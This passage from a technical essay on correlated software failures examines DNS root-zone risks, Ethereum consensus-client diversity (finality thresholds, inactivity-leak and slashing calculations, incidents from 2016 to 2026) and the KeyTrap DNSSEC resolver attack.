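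Caching, which keeps good records available during an outage, would make this worse by keeping a bad record in use after its correction. The service levels that IANA (2026) published for May require Verisign to publish an emergency correction within six hours of receiving it. Resolvers could keep using the wrong fingerprint for up to a day after that. The root zone carries a checksum that lets operators detect a damaged copy, but it would not reveal a wrong entry that was already in the file when Verisign computed it.

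Protection against such mistakes has to come from checks before publication. Verisign presented its safeguards for producing and signing the root zone at the operators' meeting in July 2026, according to the Root Server Operators' *July 2026 Meeting Report* (2026). Variety among root servers also does not protect resolvers from their own faults, such as KeyTrap, which did not affect root servers.

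On 11 October 2026, the root switched to a new master key, on which all its other signatures depend. This planned change affected every root server, as an error in the root's data would. A resolver that checks signatures but did not yet trust the new key would reject the root's data, whichever root server it asked. To prevent this, the root servers had published the new key since January 2025 so that resolvers could pick it up in advance. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement that the change went as planned and that ICANN was assessing reports of some affected systems. The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027, again at every root server.

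## What happens when most Ethereum validators run the same client?

A DNS resolver needs only one working root server, but Ethereum needs a two-thirds vote of its validators, the participants who have deposited ether, to make a block final. A faulty client can therefore do damage by crashing, which takes away votes needed to reach two-thirds, or by continuing to run and voting for something wrong.

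### How a block becomes final

Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots. The protocol picks one validator to propose a block in each slot, and if that validator is offline, the slot stays empty. Thirty-two slots make an epoch, which lasts 6.4 minutes. Every validator votes once per epoch, with a weight proportional to its deposit.

This vote, the attestation, names the block that the validator takes to be the newest on the chain. If two chains compete, validators build on the one with more votes. The attestation also names two checkpoints, a source and a target. A checkpoint is the first block of an epoch. The source already has votes from validators with two thirds of the stake, and the target is the checkpoint the validator wants to add. If validators with two thirds of the stake vote for the link from checkpoint 100 to checkpoint 101, checkpoint 101 becomes "justified". If two thirds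 then vote for the link from 101 to 102, checkpoint 101 becomes final. The Ethereum Foundation's *Mainnet Merge Announcement* (2022) gives the time to finality as two epochs, or about 13 minutes, under normal conditions.

Each validator depends on a consensus client, which handles votes, and an execution client, which runs transactions. Before accepting a block, the consensus client has the execution client check whether the transactions are valid. Ethereum's *Bellatrix* specification allows only true or false as the result. If the execution client wrongly returns "true", the consensus client will vote for an invalid block. Suppose five consensus clients each have a fifth of the stake, but validators with 80% of the stake use the same execution client. A bug in that execution client affects all of those validators, so Ethereum needs a variety of both consensus and execution clients.

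*Finalized no. 33*, by Ethereum Foundation researcher Danny Ryan (2022), set out three thresholds for a single client's share of the stake. At the time, one consensus client, Prysm, appeared to have more than two thirds.

| Client's share of the stake | What a bug in it can do |
|---|---|
| more than one third | stop blocks from becoming final |
| more than one half | decide which chain is in the lead |
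| more than two thirds | make a faulty chain final |

### If the client crashes

*Run the majority client at your own peril* (Dankrad Feist, 2022) considers a block that crashes every copy of one client. If validators running that client hold less than a third of the stake, the others still have the two thirds needed to finalize blocks. The offline validators pay a small penalty, roughly equal to what they would have earned.

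If a client with 40% of the stake crashes, the remaining 60% is less than the two thirds needed for finality, so finality stops. The chain still produces blocks, but about 40% of slots are empty, and people can make payments without being sure that they will stand. If 70% of validators go offline, the chain slows further, but the damage is of the same kind. Whether the client's share exceeds one half or two thirds matters little in a crash, because a crashed client casts no votes.

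Operators can recover by installing a repaired version or changing clients. Feist expected a repair within hours, or a few days at most, and a loss of less than 1% of the deposit. He assumed an earlier, milder penalty, but under the current one an absent validator takes about two and a half days to lose 1%, so his estimate still holds if the repair comes sooner than that.

### How the inactivity leak restores finality

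If the operators don't return, the protocol reduces their deposits until the other validators hold two thirds of the total still deposited. This process, called the inactivity leak, starts once the chain has gone more than four epochs, or about 26 minutes, without finality. It first happened on the main network in May 2023.

The protocol keeps an inactivity score for each validator and adds four points for every epoch it misses. In each epoch, the validator loses its balance multiplied by its score and divided by 4 × 2²⁴. After *t* missed epochs the score is 4*t*, so the loss in that epoch is *t*/2²⁴ of the balance. Upgrading Ethereum's *Inactivity leak*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's technical book on the protocol, treats this as a continuous process:

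dB/dt = −tB / 2²⁴

The solution gives the balance after *N* epochs, starting from B₀:

B(N) = B₀ × exp(−N² / 2²⁵)

The protocol calculates the penalty from a rounded balance, so the actual penalty changes in small steps, but the formula approximates it closely. In Edgington's simulation, a balance takes 4,686 epochs to fall from 32 ETH to 16.75 ETH, and the formula gives 4,661.

| Time absent during the leak | Share of deposit lost |
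|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.15% |
| 3 days | 1.3% |
| 1 week | 7% |
| 2 weeks | 26% |
| 3 weeks | 49% |
| 4 weeks | 69% |

Now suppose that 40% of the stake goes offline and stays offline. For the other 60% to make up two thirds of the total, the total has to shrink from 100 to 90, so the absent validators' 40 has to fall to 30. They must therefore be down to 75% of their original balances. Setting the exponential equal to 0.75 gives

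N = √(2²⁵ × ln(1/0.75)) ≈ 3,100 epochs,

or about 14 days. By then the protocol has destroyed a tenth of all the deposited ether. The validators that kept voting have lost nothing to the leak, but they have earned nothing for their attestations either. The designers withheld these rewards so that nobody could profit by knocking other validators offline.

The leak also removes a validator from the voting set once its balance falls to about 16 ETH. Edgington therefore takes 4,686 epochs, almost three weeks, as a rough upper limit on the time to recover finality, though he notes that validators must queue to leave, which complicates the estimate. *Inactivity leak under MaxEB (EIP-7251)*, by Sigma Prime, the company that develops the Lighthouse client, shows that this queue would take months to clear if more than a third of validators had to leave. Finality therefore returns mainly because absent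 validators' balances shrink, and most of them end up well below 16 ETH. With 70% of the stake absent, the formula gives 32 days.

Many guides understate these losses. Feist put the loss at 20% after three weeks and mentioned that the rate would later double. Nixo, Behrens and Coffey, in *Execution Client Diversity*, repeated his 20% figure after the increase had taken effect. The divisor of 2²⁴ dates from Bellatrix. Neither Ethereum's *Electra*, the specification for a 2025 upgrade, nor Fusaka, which went live in December 2025, changed it. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, was still only on test networks in late November 2026, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

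### If the client accepts an invalid block

A consensus bug makes a client disagree with the others about which blocks are valid. Feist's example is a bug that lets somebody create ether out of nothing. Validators running the faulty client accept a block that does this and build chain A on it. The others reject the block and build chain B. Both chains are valid under the faulty client's rules, so it follows whichever has more votes.

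If validators running the faulty client hold less than half the stake, chain B soon has more votes and the faulty client moves to it. The network loses one or a few blocks, and most users notice nothing. If they hold between half and two thirds, chain A stays ahead, but neither chain can reach finality. Users see two conflicting records until developers find the bug. After the repair, the client rejects chain A as invalid and joins chain B. Feist thought this would probably take less than a day and cost the client's users less than 1% of their deposits. If they hold more than two thirds, chain A can become final in about 13 minutes, probably too fast for anyone to intervene.

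Ryan's first threshold is one third, but in this example a share between one third and one half does little harm because of the type of bug. If the faulty client also rejects correct blocks, for instance because it calculates a different balance for some account, its validators cannot move to chain B even when B has more votes. B then lacks their votes, just as if they had crashed. *Ethereum client diversity part 2 execution layer diversity*, by Kiln, a company that runs validators, describes how each group sees its own consistent chain, with gaps where the other group should have proposed blocks.

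Each chain also keeps its own record of deposits. Chain A applies the leak to the validators on B, and chain B applies it to those on A. If nobody intervenes, the formula shows how long each chain takes to reach finality:

| Faulty client's share | Faulty chain becomes final after | Correct chain becomes final after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 days | 21 days |
| 60% | 14 days | 27 days |
| 65% | 7 days | 29 days |
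| 70% | 13 minutes | 32 days |

Developers therefore have a week to repair a client with 65% of the stake, but almost no time if it has 70%. Upgrading Ethereum's *Diversity* describes reuniting the two chains as effectively impossible once they have finalized conflicting blocks.

A split still has an advantage over everyone running the same faulty client, because exchanges can detect it. An exchange can run two clients, compare the results and suspend deposits as soon as they differ. If everyone ran the same faulty client, no second chain would appear and exchanges would keep trading. Feist thinks a few minutes could be enough for an attacker to sell the new ether so widely that nobody could reverse only the attacker's transactions.

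### Why validators on the wrong chain cannot switch back

The 70% case is so bad because validators remain bound by their earlier votes even after the client is repaired. Under the protocol's slashing rules, a validator may not vote for two different targets in the same epoch. It also may not cast a vote that "surrounds" another of its votes, meaning a vote whose link starts earlier and ends later than the other's.

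Suppose both chains share checkpoint 100, and the invalid block comes just after it. The faulty validators vote for the link from 100 to 101 on chain A, then for the link from 101 to 102. Because they hold 70% of the stake, these votes finalize checkpoint 101. The client's developers then fix the bug, and the validators want to switch to chain B. The last justified checkpoint on chain B is still 100, so a useful vote there has to start at 100.

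- A vote from 100 to 101 or 102 on chain B would be their second vote for that epoch.
- A vote from 100 to 103, or to anything later, would surround their earlier vote from 101 to 102.

Either vote would get them slashed. New software cannot help because they have already signed and published the old votes. They have to wait until the other 30% can justify a newer checkpoint on chain B by themselves. The former majority can then vote from that checkpoint without breaking a rule. Feist calculates that they would lose 79% of their deposits before then, and the leak formula gives the same result.

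A client with 60% of the stake does not trap its users in this way. Checkpoint 101 on chain A never gets two thirds of the votes, so all of the users' votes on chain A start at checkpoint 100. A later vote on chain B also starts at checkpoint 100, so it does not surround any of those earlier votes. The users can therefore join chain B as soon as they have the repaired client.

*Upgrading Ethereum* recommends that trapped validators stop voting and withdraw, but few could leave in time because Electra limits exits to 256 ETH per epoch. If validators had deposited 32 million ETH in total, as in Sigma Prime's simulation, a trapped 70% would need more than a year to leave. Only about 8% of them could get out in the 32 days before chain B recovered.

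The protocol does not slash validators just for voting for an invalid block. Feist explained that proving a block invalid can require gigabytes of data about every account, while two contradictory votes are enough to prove an offense. He also thought slashing for invalid blocks would expose users of small clients to serious penalties for ordinary bugs.

### A penalty that depends on how many others fail

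When the protocol does slash a validator, most of the punishment depends on how much other stake it slashes at around the same time. The correlation penalty takes this share of the deposit:

min(1, 3 × slashed share of the stake)

The penalty depends on the share of all stake slashed between 18 days before the offence and 18 days after it. If validators holding 1% of the stake break the rules in that period, each loses 3% of its deposit. If they hold 10%, each loses 30%, and if they hold a third, each loses everything.

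Part 2 of *Upgrading Ethereum* explains why the multiplier is three. Two conflicting blocks can both become final only if each gets votes from at least two thirds of the stake. Two groups of that size must overlap by at least a third of the stake, and the validators in the overlap have broken the rules by voting for both blocks. With a multiplier of three, even the smallest group that could carry out this attack loses its whole deposit.

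There is also a fixed penalty, which used to be 1/32 of the deposit. Electra cut it to 1/4,096, or about 0.008 ETH for a 32 ETH deposit. *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade* (Modali and Natale, 2025) dates the change to 7 May 2025. An isolated mistake now costs much less, but the correlation penalty is unchanged.

A client could trigger this penalty directly if a bug made it sign contradictory votes. Feist considered that extremely unlikely, because a small separate program checks each vote before signing it and the rules take only a few lines of code. According to Upgrading Ethereum's *Slashing*, nearly all slashings so far happened because operators ran the same validator on two machines at once.

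Trapped validators are a more likely source of mass slashing, since many might start voting on chain B out of impatience or ignorance. If validators holding a third of the total stake did this within the same period, they would lose their entire deposits instead of 79%. Even a few validators couldn't get out cheaply by being slashed, because a slashed validator remains subject to the leak for about 36 days.

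### Why the best-tested client can be the riskiest

The protocol cannot pay validators to choose an unpopular client, because it has no reliable way to tell which client they run. But it can penalize validators more heavily when many fail at once, as can happen when they share a client. The leak and the correlation penalty both do this, which gives operators a selfish reason to avoid the majority client. Ryan's advice was "Be selfish (rational)! Run a minority client".

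An example with invented probabilities shows how strong this reason could be. Suppose the majority client has 70% of the stake and a 0.1% chance per year of making an invalid block final. A smaller client with 10% of the stake is ten times as likely to fail, with a 1% chance per year of a bug that takes it offline for a week. A week offline costs about 0.18% of the deposit in penalties and missed rewards, at the rate Feist gave for 2022.

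| | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority client | 0.1% | 79% | 0.079% |
| Smaller client | 1% | 0.18% | 0.0018% |

Although the majority client is the better program, its users' expected loss is more than 40 times that of the minority client's users. For the two losses to be equal, the majority client would have to be over 400 times less likely to fail than the minority client.

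Nixo and colleagues, who advise validators, called Geth, then the dominant execution client, reliable and "battle-tested". They still urged large operators to move some of their validators to other clients, because Geth's share made even a rare bug so costly. They had held back this advice earlier because they didn't think the alternatives were reliable enough for commercial use. *Improving Network Resilience Despite a Supermajority Client*, a post on an Ethereum developers' forum, says that a client this dominant needs "100% correctness" in the code that decides which blocks are valid. More testing can make bugs rarer, but it doesn't reduce the loss when one gets through.

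The incentive is weaker in absolute terms than the comparison makes it seem. An expected loss of 0.079% a year on a 32 ETH deposit is about 0.025 ETH. An operator who finds the majority client easier to run might reasonably accept that loss, unless they consider even a small chance of losing most of the deposit unacceptable.

### Would the community rescue the majority?

The calculation also assumes that the rules won't change. But people can change the clients, and a disaster that cost most validators most of their deposits would create enormous pressure to do so. Nixo and colleagues list three possible responses to a final but invalid chain. The community could penalise the affected validators severely, remove them without a severe penalty, or accept the invalid chain because most validators had followed it.

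To accept the chain, the other teams would have to change their clients, and the specification, to reproduce the bug. According to *Upgrading Ethereum*, this might be possible for a trivial bug, such as a wrongly applied limit, but not for many others. Accepting the chain would also be unfair, because validators whose clients had worked correctly would pay penalties for being absent from it. If the bug had created a vast amount of ether, accepting the chain would devalue everyone's holdings, and the community would have a strong reason to refuse.

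In 2016, Ethereum's users changed its record to return ether that an attacker had taken from an investment fund called The DAO, and those who objected kept the old chain going as Ethereum Classic. The fault was in the fund's own code, not in a client, but the episode showed operators that a large enough loss can lead users to change the record.

In the example above, an operator would need to be about 98% sure of a full rescue for the majority client's expected loss to be as low as the smaller client's. Few people could justify that much confidence. But an operator who already prefers the majority client for convenience needs much less confidence to choose it, because even a 50% chance of rescue cuts the expected loss to about 0.013 ETH a year. A rescue also becomes more likely as the client's share grows, because more validators would need one. The threat of penalties is therefore least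 credible when one client has almost all the stake, which is also when the network most needs that client's operators to switch.

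## What happened when Ethereum clients failed?

No client failure has yet forced Ethereum's users to decide whether to rescue a majority. But clients have failed often enough, on the main network and on test networks, to check parts of the theory.

Until September 2022, miners on the main network competed to add blocks by performing computations, and each node followed the valid chain with the most computation behind it. There were no validators, votes or finality. A node ran a single client, usually Geth. In 2016 attackers found a way to make Geth perform a slow disk operation tens of thousands of times per block. According to *Client diversity*, clients without this weakness kept Ethereum running while Geth's developers fixed it. The page promotes client diversity and gives no figures for the clients' shares or for how much the network slowed, so it is weak evidence of how much the other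 clients helped.

### Two splits between old and new versions of Geth

On 11 November 2020 the Ethereum network split in two, with copies of Geth on both sides. *Geth v1.9.17 Post Mortem*, by Geth developer Péter Szilágyi (karalabe, 2020), traced the split to a bug in a version from a year earlier, which let a transaction overwrite data that Geth still needed. John Youngseok Yang reported the bug in July 2020, and Geth's developers fixed it five days later without telling users that the release contained a security fix. The fixed version agreed with Besu, Nethermind and OpenEthereum, but no longer with older copies of Geth.

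In November somebody sent a transaction that triggered the bug. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2020-26241 Detail*, a US government record, describes the vulnerable nodes as rejecting the canonical chain, the one everyone else accepts. Most operators had updated by then, but Infura, a company that runs nodes for many applications, had not. CoinDesk reported that most of Ethereum's financial applications stopped working for a few hours. Three other clients had implemented the rule correctly, but that did little to help applications that got all their data from Infura.

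Szilágyi defended the silence, arguing that operators take weeks or months to update and that announcing a security fix helps attackers find the flaw. Dankrad Feist replied under his post that the team could have marked a later release as critical without giving the reason. Another reader suggested warning the large providers privately.

For the next such bug, Geth's developers tried announcing the fix. "Let's see which works better," Szilágyi wrote (CoinDesk, 2021). The bug was in the same built-in function as before, which copies data within a transaction's memory. Suppose the memory holds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and a transaction copies the first four values one place to the right. The function should also return those four values, 0, 1, 2, 3. Geth kept the returned values in the same memory it was overwriting, so they became 0, 0, 1, 2. A transaction that used them would have a different result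 in Geth than in other clients.

According to Geth's *Minority split 2021-08-27 post mortem* (2021), the developers received the bug report on 17 August and checked that OpenEthereum, Nethermind and Besu were unaffected. The next day they announced that a security release was coming, which in hindsight they called "a dangerous decision". They published the release on 24 August but withheld the details of the bug. Three days later somebody exploited it on Ethereum, 12 minutes after the same attack hit BSC, a separate blockchain whose software derives from Geth.

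Unlock Blockchain reported that Geth ran on nearly 75% of nodes and that 73% of those had an old version, which puts about 54% of all nodes at risk. The developers nevertheless called it a minority split, because most miners stayed on the correct chain. Miners' computing power, rather than the number of nodes, determined which chain grew faster. Under today's rules, if 54% of the stake had been on the old versions, neither chain could have reached finality until enough operators updated.

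### Medalla and the four-hour clock error

Medalla was a public test network for the voting system that Ethereum later adopted. Its most common client, Prysm, asked six internet servers for the time and averaged their replies. On 14 August 2020 one server's clock was 24 hours fast, so the average moved every Prysm node's clock forward by four hours (Terence, Raul and Preston, 2020, *#10 roughtime response*). Taking the median would have avoided the problem, since the other five servers agreed. Prysm's developers had thought using six servers made a global failure unlikely.

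Prysm's validators began producing blocks and votes for slots four hours in the future, which other nodes rejected. *Validated, staking on eth2* (Beekhuizen, 2020) puts Prysm's share of the network at about 62%, while Sigma Prime's *Update 28* puts it at around 70%. Either way, the remaining validators fell far short of the two thirds needed for finality, so finality stopped.

Prysm nodes had the wrong time, so they expected blocks that they could not find, and they flooded the network with thousands of short competing branches. Nodes running other clients kept correct time, but they fell behind or ran out of memory while working out which branch to follow. A large enough failure in one client can therefore harm clients that don't have the bug.

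The faulty time server corrected itself after about 90 minutes, before Prysm's developers had released a fix, but the incident lasted five days, according to Ryan (2020) in *eth2 quick update no. 15*. The hurried fix was also flawed, so the developers told users to go back to the previous version. Some nodes then could not catch up with the chain because so many were trying at once.

The validators had also signed votes for slots four hours ahead, so voting again when those slots arrived could get them slashed. Prysm's record of past votes should have prevented this, but the developers had erased it on their own 1,024 validators while installing the fix, and they expected to lose at least 800 of them. Beekhuizen estimated that between 3,500 and 5,000 validators were slashed across the network, many of them because their operators had turned the protection off. With the correlation penalty,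 each lost about 16 ETH, half its deposit. Test ether has no value, but on the main network these penalties would have cost far more than the clock error itself.

Beekhuizen also considered what would have happened if Prysm had run on only 20% of nodes and 85% of all validators had been online. The other clients would then have supplied 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the votes, just over the two thirds needed. This assumes that, with fewer branches to handle, the other clients would have kept working normally.

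### May 2023: old votes overload two clients

The main network first lost finality eight months after it began using validators. Before a client accepts a vote, it has to check that the protocol assigned the validator who cast it to vote at that time. It checks this against the chain's state, which includes a record of every validator. The state needed for a current vote is already in memory, but when a vote named a block from two epochs earlier, Prysm had to rebuild the old state by replaying blocks. Prysm stored the rebuilt states, but its storage soon filled up and it rebuilt the same state repeatedly, sometimes starting before the previous attempt had finished.

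Such old votes are valid. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* explains that some clients, including Lighthouse, send them when their execution client stops responding. They had always been present on the network, but the number of validators had been growing and a wave of new deposits made each rebuild slower. On 11 May, Prysm and a second client, Teku, ran out of computing capacity and their validators began missing their turns. It happened again the next day. Thiery (2023), in *Cascading Network Effects on Ethereum's Finality*, measured both incidents:

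| | 11 May | 12 May |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 25 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Lowest participation, as a share of the stake | 40.9% | 30.7% |
| Typical number of empty slots per epoch, out of 32 | 10.5 | 15.5 |
| Highest number of empty slots in an epoch | 18 | 21 |

Prysm had about 33% of the network and normal participation was around 99%, so losing Prysm alone would have left about 66%. Teku accounts for part of the drop below 66%. Thiery also describes a cascade in which overloaded nodes lost connections to others, which delayed blocks and votes that were otherwise fine.

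Lighthouse stayed up because it dropped the old votes instead of checking them. Prysm's developers concluded that this was the better choice that day, but only because the network had not split into competing branches. They had designed Prysm to track many branches so it could find the correct one in a badly split network, as Medalla had been. In such a network, Lighthouse nodes would have failed to pass on votes that others needed. Each design suits different conditions, and nobody can know in advance which conditions will occur. Running both gives some protection in either case, even if neither program has a bug in the ordinary sense.

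Both times, the network recovered before anyone released a fix. The second incident lasted long enough to start the inactivity leak, which cost absent validators an estimated 28 ETH in total. Including missed rewards, the average loss was less than 0.00015 ETH per validator, or about $0.27 according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU*. Thiery found that the median wait for a transaction to enter a block rose from 6.65 to 12.4 seconds during the second incident, but that fees did not rise significantly. Exchanges that wait for finality before crediting deposits would have noticed a longer delay.

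A few days later, developers reproduced the failure on a private test network. They used as many validators as the main network, processed a similar wave of deposits, and ran a version of Lighthouse modified to send old votes. Participation fell as it had on the main network. The next day they installed corrected versions of Prysm and Teku, and participation returned to normal even though the old votes kept coming, which is good evidence that they had found the cause. The public test network had not revealed the problem beforehand. Prysm's developers pointed out that this network had only 457,000 validators, compared with more than 560,000 on the main network.

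### January 2024: faults in two small clients

Two Ethereum execution clients failed in January 2024, first Besu, used by about 5% of validators, and then Nethermind, used by about 8%. CoinDesk's *Bug That Took Down 8% of Ethereum's Validators Sparks Worries* reports that Nethermind's developers released a fix within hours and that some of its validators paid modest penalties. Validators using other clients kept the chain running. Even if both clients had failed on the same day, about 87% of the stake would have stayed online.

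The faults attracted attention mainly because around 85% of validators then used Geth. CoinDesk added that Geth had never had a critical outage like those two. That claim is generous to Geth, given the attacks of 2016 and the chain splits of 2020 and 2021.

### December 2025: one client fails and finality holds

On 4 December 2025, the day after the Fusaka upgrade, old votes overloaded Prysm again. This time the votes referred to a block from the previous epoch, probably because the nodes that sent them had fallen behind. A recent code change made Prysm rebuild the state for each of these votes. For one typical vote, it replayed 11 blocks, then the empty slots after them, then the calculations that close an epoch. Some of the developers' nodes attempted this more than 700 times at once. The change had run on test networks for a month without triggering the fault, because too few validators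 there were out of sync.

Nearly all Prysm nodes were affected. Over 42 epochs (about four and a half hours), 248 of 1,344 slots (18.5%) were empty. Validator participation fell to a low of 75%, but the chain kept finalizing throughout. The Ethereum Foundation's *Post Fusaka issues summary* records a fall from about 97% to 77% and attributes the difference to Prysm's share of the network. Blocks also arrived late. A built-in safeguard made validators stop buying ready-made blocks from specialist builders and assemble their own.

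Prysm's developers estimate that validators missed about 382 ETH in rewards. That looks high compared with 2023, when they estimated that 65% of validators missed eight epochs and lost about 50 ETH in rewards for votes. At the same rate, a quarter of validators missing all 42 epochs would have lost about 100 ETH. Total rewards had grown with the stake since then, but probably not enough to explain a nearly fourfold difference, and the developers do not explain their calculation in the post-mortem.

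The repair was unusually easy because the version operators were already running included an alternative way of checking votes, which they could turn on with a single setting. Prysm's developers announced this at 4:34 UTC, nearly two hours after the trouble began, and participation was back above 95% by 7:12. However, Pingoru's *Ethereum Validator Attestation Issue* (2025) records that some validators run by the company Blockdaemon missed more votes after upgrading to one of the versions with the permanent fix. That problem was not marked as resolved until January.

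### What if Lighthouse had failed instead?

The same post-mortem suggests that Lighthouse may have had more than 56% of the network by 12 December. The table shows how much of the stake would still vote if 97% normally voted and all of a client's validators went offline.

| Client that fails | Share | Votes left | Finality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nethermind, January 2024 | 8% | 89% | continues |
| Prysm, as measured by the drop in votes | 20% | 77% | continues |
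| Prysm, as estimated in October 2025 | 31% | 66% | stops, by a narrow margin |
| Lighthouse, December 2025 | 56% | 41% | stops |
| Geth, January 2024 | 85% | 12% | stops |

The difference between the two figures for Prysm matters because its share of the stake determines whether its failure would stop finality, and nobody knows that share exactly. *Client diversity* put it at about 31% a few weeks before the incident, using a program that guesses which client a node is running. If that much of the stake had gone offline, finality would have stopped. The threshold is slightly below the usual one third because some validators are always absent. With normal participation of 97%, losing a client with just over 30% of the stake is enough to stop finality.

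With Lighthouse down, more than half of all slots would have been empty. Finality could not have resumed until about 46% of Lighthouse's validators came back, raising participation from 41% to two thirds. Prysm had regained about a quarter of its lost votes by 4:45 and two thirds by 6:00. At that pace, Lighthouse would have regained enough at about 5:20, some two and a half hours after the trouble started, and finality would have resumed roughly two epochs later. Even a validator absent for all 42 epochs would have lost only about 0.005% of its deposit to the inactivity leak.

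This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that Lighthouse's operators could also fix the problem with one setting, and that the other clients could handle a network in which most validators had disappeared, which some of them could not do on Medalla.

A bug that made Lighthouse accept invalid blocks would have been worse, splitting the chain until developers fixed the client. Prysm's developers called Lighthouse's 56% share "dangerously close" to the two-thirds threshold. The true share may have been somewhat smaller, since figures from the analytics firm MigaLabs, republished by Binance, put Lighthouse at 52.55% of nodes in early December.

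### Frequent faults, and few serious ones

Client bugs are far more common than outages. The Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* lists important bugs from between September 2024 and December 2025 in all 11 clients it covers. Erigon, for instance, calculated the wrong state for a valid block. Nethermind wrongly rejected a block in the same week as the Prysm outage, but only for a few users who had compiled it in an unusual way. Blockworks' *Ethereum’s Shapella Upgrade Went Through Despite ‘Ridiculous Bug’* describes a Prysm fault in April 2023 that did not stop an upgrade, although about 40% of nodes ran Prysm.

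In 2026, developers and outside testers found more weaknesses, but news coverage up to early December mentions no outage of a whole client. As of late July, Prysm's list of main-network incidents had no entry after December 2025. BTC-ECHO's German article *KI entdeckt kritische Sicherheitslücke im Ethereum-Netzwerk* reports that the Ethereum Foundation used AI agents to find a flaw in gossipsub, the protocol that nodes use to pass messages on. The flaw, which developers have since fixed, would have let an attacker crash validators remotely. *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Besu's developers released fixes on 27 July for weaknesses that the security firm CertiK had found, and published the details on 14 August.

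EconoTimes' *Sigma Prime Flags Lighthouse Beacon-Node Security Patch as High Priority* reports that Lighthouse's developers released a high-priority security update on 9 November without describing the flaws. Geth's developers had taken the same approach in August 2021, and an attacker exploited the flaw within three days. Three weeks after the Lighthouse release, CoinGape's *Ethereum Developers Propose New Lighthouse Security Checks Amid Network Validation Concerns* described further proposed fixes to Lighthouse but mentioned no attack on the network.

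Some failures affect only one operator. In April 2026 a damaged Geth database stopped a group of validators working for Lido, a service that stakes ether for its users. According to the operator's *[Post-Mortem] Execution Layer Data Corruption Incident*, the missed rewards came to 0.9778 ETH. Other operators' copies of Geth were unaffected, so this was an ordinary equipment failure, and even a backup machine running the same client could have covered it.

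On the main network since 2022, faults in a single client with a small share have stayed contained. Finality failed only in May 2023, when two clients with a large combined share failed at the same time. This fits the thresholds well, although there have been too few incidents to test them precisely.

### How close has Ethereum come to the worst case?

No supermajority client has ever finalized an invalid chain on the main network, so the 79% losses in the previous section are calculated from the protocol's rules, and nobody has suffered them. This record is weak evidence that the risk is small. Ethereum has had finality for just over four years, and even if the chance of such a disaster were 50% a year, there would be about a 6% chance of going four years without one. The danger also existed only while a single client had more than two thirds of the stake.

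Geth's history is more informative. The bug behind the 2020 split was in every new release for eight months before Yang reported it, and Geth ran on about three quarters of nodes the following year. If an attacker had found the bug first, under today's voting rules and with Geth running that share of the stake, Geth's validators could have finalized a chain that every other client rejected. karalabe wrote that the Geth team had also fixed several other bugs of this type without ever publishing them, and had helped fix some in Nethermind, Besu and Parity. Geth has therefore had both bugs serious enough and a share large enough to cause the worst case, though Ethereum's rules at the time had no finality.

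Failures on test networks partly show what could happen on the main network. On Kintsugi, which developers used to prepare for the 2022 change, Nethermind and Besu accepted an invalid block. According to the Ethereum Foundation's notes, this split validators into three groups. About 46% used Geth with one of four consensus clients, about 19% used Nethermind or Besu and followed a different chain, and the remaining 35% used Geth with Teku and stopped proposing blocks. No group had two thirds of validators, so finality stopped and the developers had time to repair the clients. If 70% had used Nethermind or Besu, the same bug could have made the invalid chain final. The two thirds need not all run the same client. In February 2025, Geth, Besu and Nethermind all had a wrong setting on Holesky, another test network, according to Prysm's *Testnet postmortems*.

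## When do separately written implementations fail together?

Separately written programs can fail together if every team implements the same faulty standard, if several teams overlook the same thing, or if their programs contain the same library. Each of these has happened since 2023. A faulty standard affected DNS resolvers, a shared oversight affected the Ethereum execution clients Geth, Besu and Nethermind on Holesky, and a shared library affected Ethereum's networking code.

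### A standard that demanded too much work

DNSSEC is a standard that lets a resolver check that DNS records are genuine. The owner of a domain signs its records and publishes the keys for checking the signatures. Each signature carries a tag, a number from 0 to 65,535, that the resolver uses to find the right key. The resolver calculates a key's tag from the key itself, and two keys can happen to have the same tag. The standard therefore requires a resolver to try every key with the right tag until one works. Since 2013 it has also advised resolvers to try every signature on a record before rejecting the record.

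Both rules apply the robustness principle described earlier. An owner who is replacing a key publishes the old and new keys together for a while, and a resolver that stopped at the first mismatch would reject genuine data.

In *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail*, Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues (2024) turned the two rules into an attack they named KeyTrap. The attacker registers a domain, generates keys until many share the same tag, and publishes them with many invalid signatures that carry that tag. The signatures are easy to make because they only have to fail validation. The attacker then gets a resolver to look up a name in the domain, for instance by putting a link to an image in an email.

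With three keys and four signatures, the resolver has to try each signature with each key, for a total of 12 checks. With 30 keys and 40 signatures, the attacker sends ten times as much data and the resolver makes 1,200 checks, a hundred times as many. One DNS message can hold up to 589 keys of the most effective type and another can hold 519 signatures, so the theoretical maximum is 305,691 checks. The researchers' experiments used 582 keys and 340 signatures, or 197,880 checks, which take about three minutes at a little under a millisecond each.

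An ordinary lookup on Unbound, NLnet Labs' resolver, took about 811,500 processor instructions, while an attack lookup took 1.7 trillion, roughly two million times as many. All the popular resolver programs that checked signatures were vulnerable, including Microsoft's. Google, Cloudflare, OpenDNS and Quad9 confirmed that their public resolvers were too. The table shows how long one attack query stopped some of the programs, each running on a single processor core, from answering anyone else.

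| Resolver | Stall | What determined its length |
|---|---|---|
| BIND | 16 hours 17 minutes | an inefficient search for the next key to try |
| Unbound | 17 minutes | five repeats of the whole lookup after the first failure |
| Akamai CacheServe | 3 minutes | one pass through all the combinations |
| PowerDNS Recursor | 3 minutes | one pass through all the combinations |
| Knot Resolver | 51 seconds | a limit of 126 keys |

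BIND's stall was over a thousand times as long as Knot's, so the code behind the interface made a large difference. BIND stalled for 16 hours because it had a weakness of its own on top of the one in the standard. Knot's advantage was accidental, and its developers treated the limit behind it as a bug and removed it. But even Knot's 51 seconds is too long for users, and an attacker can repeat the query. Sending 13 queries every 90 seconds to a copy of Unbound running on four cores blocked practically all other lookups throughout a two-hour test. A company with BIND as its main resolver and Unbound as a backup could have lost both, because a device that gets no reply from one often sends the same query to the other.

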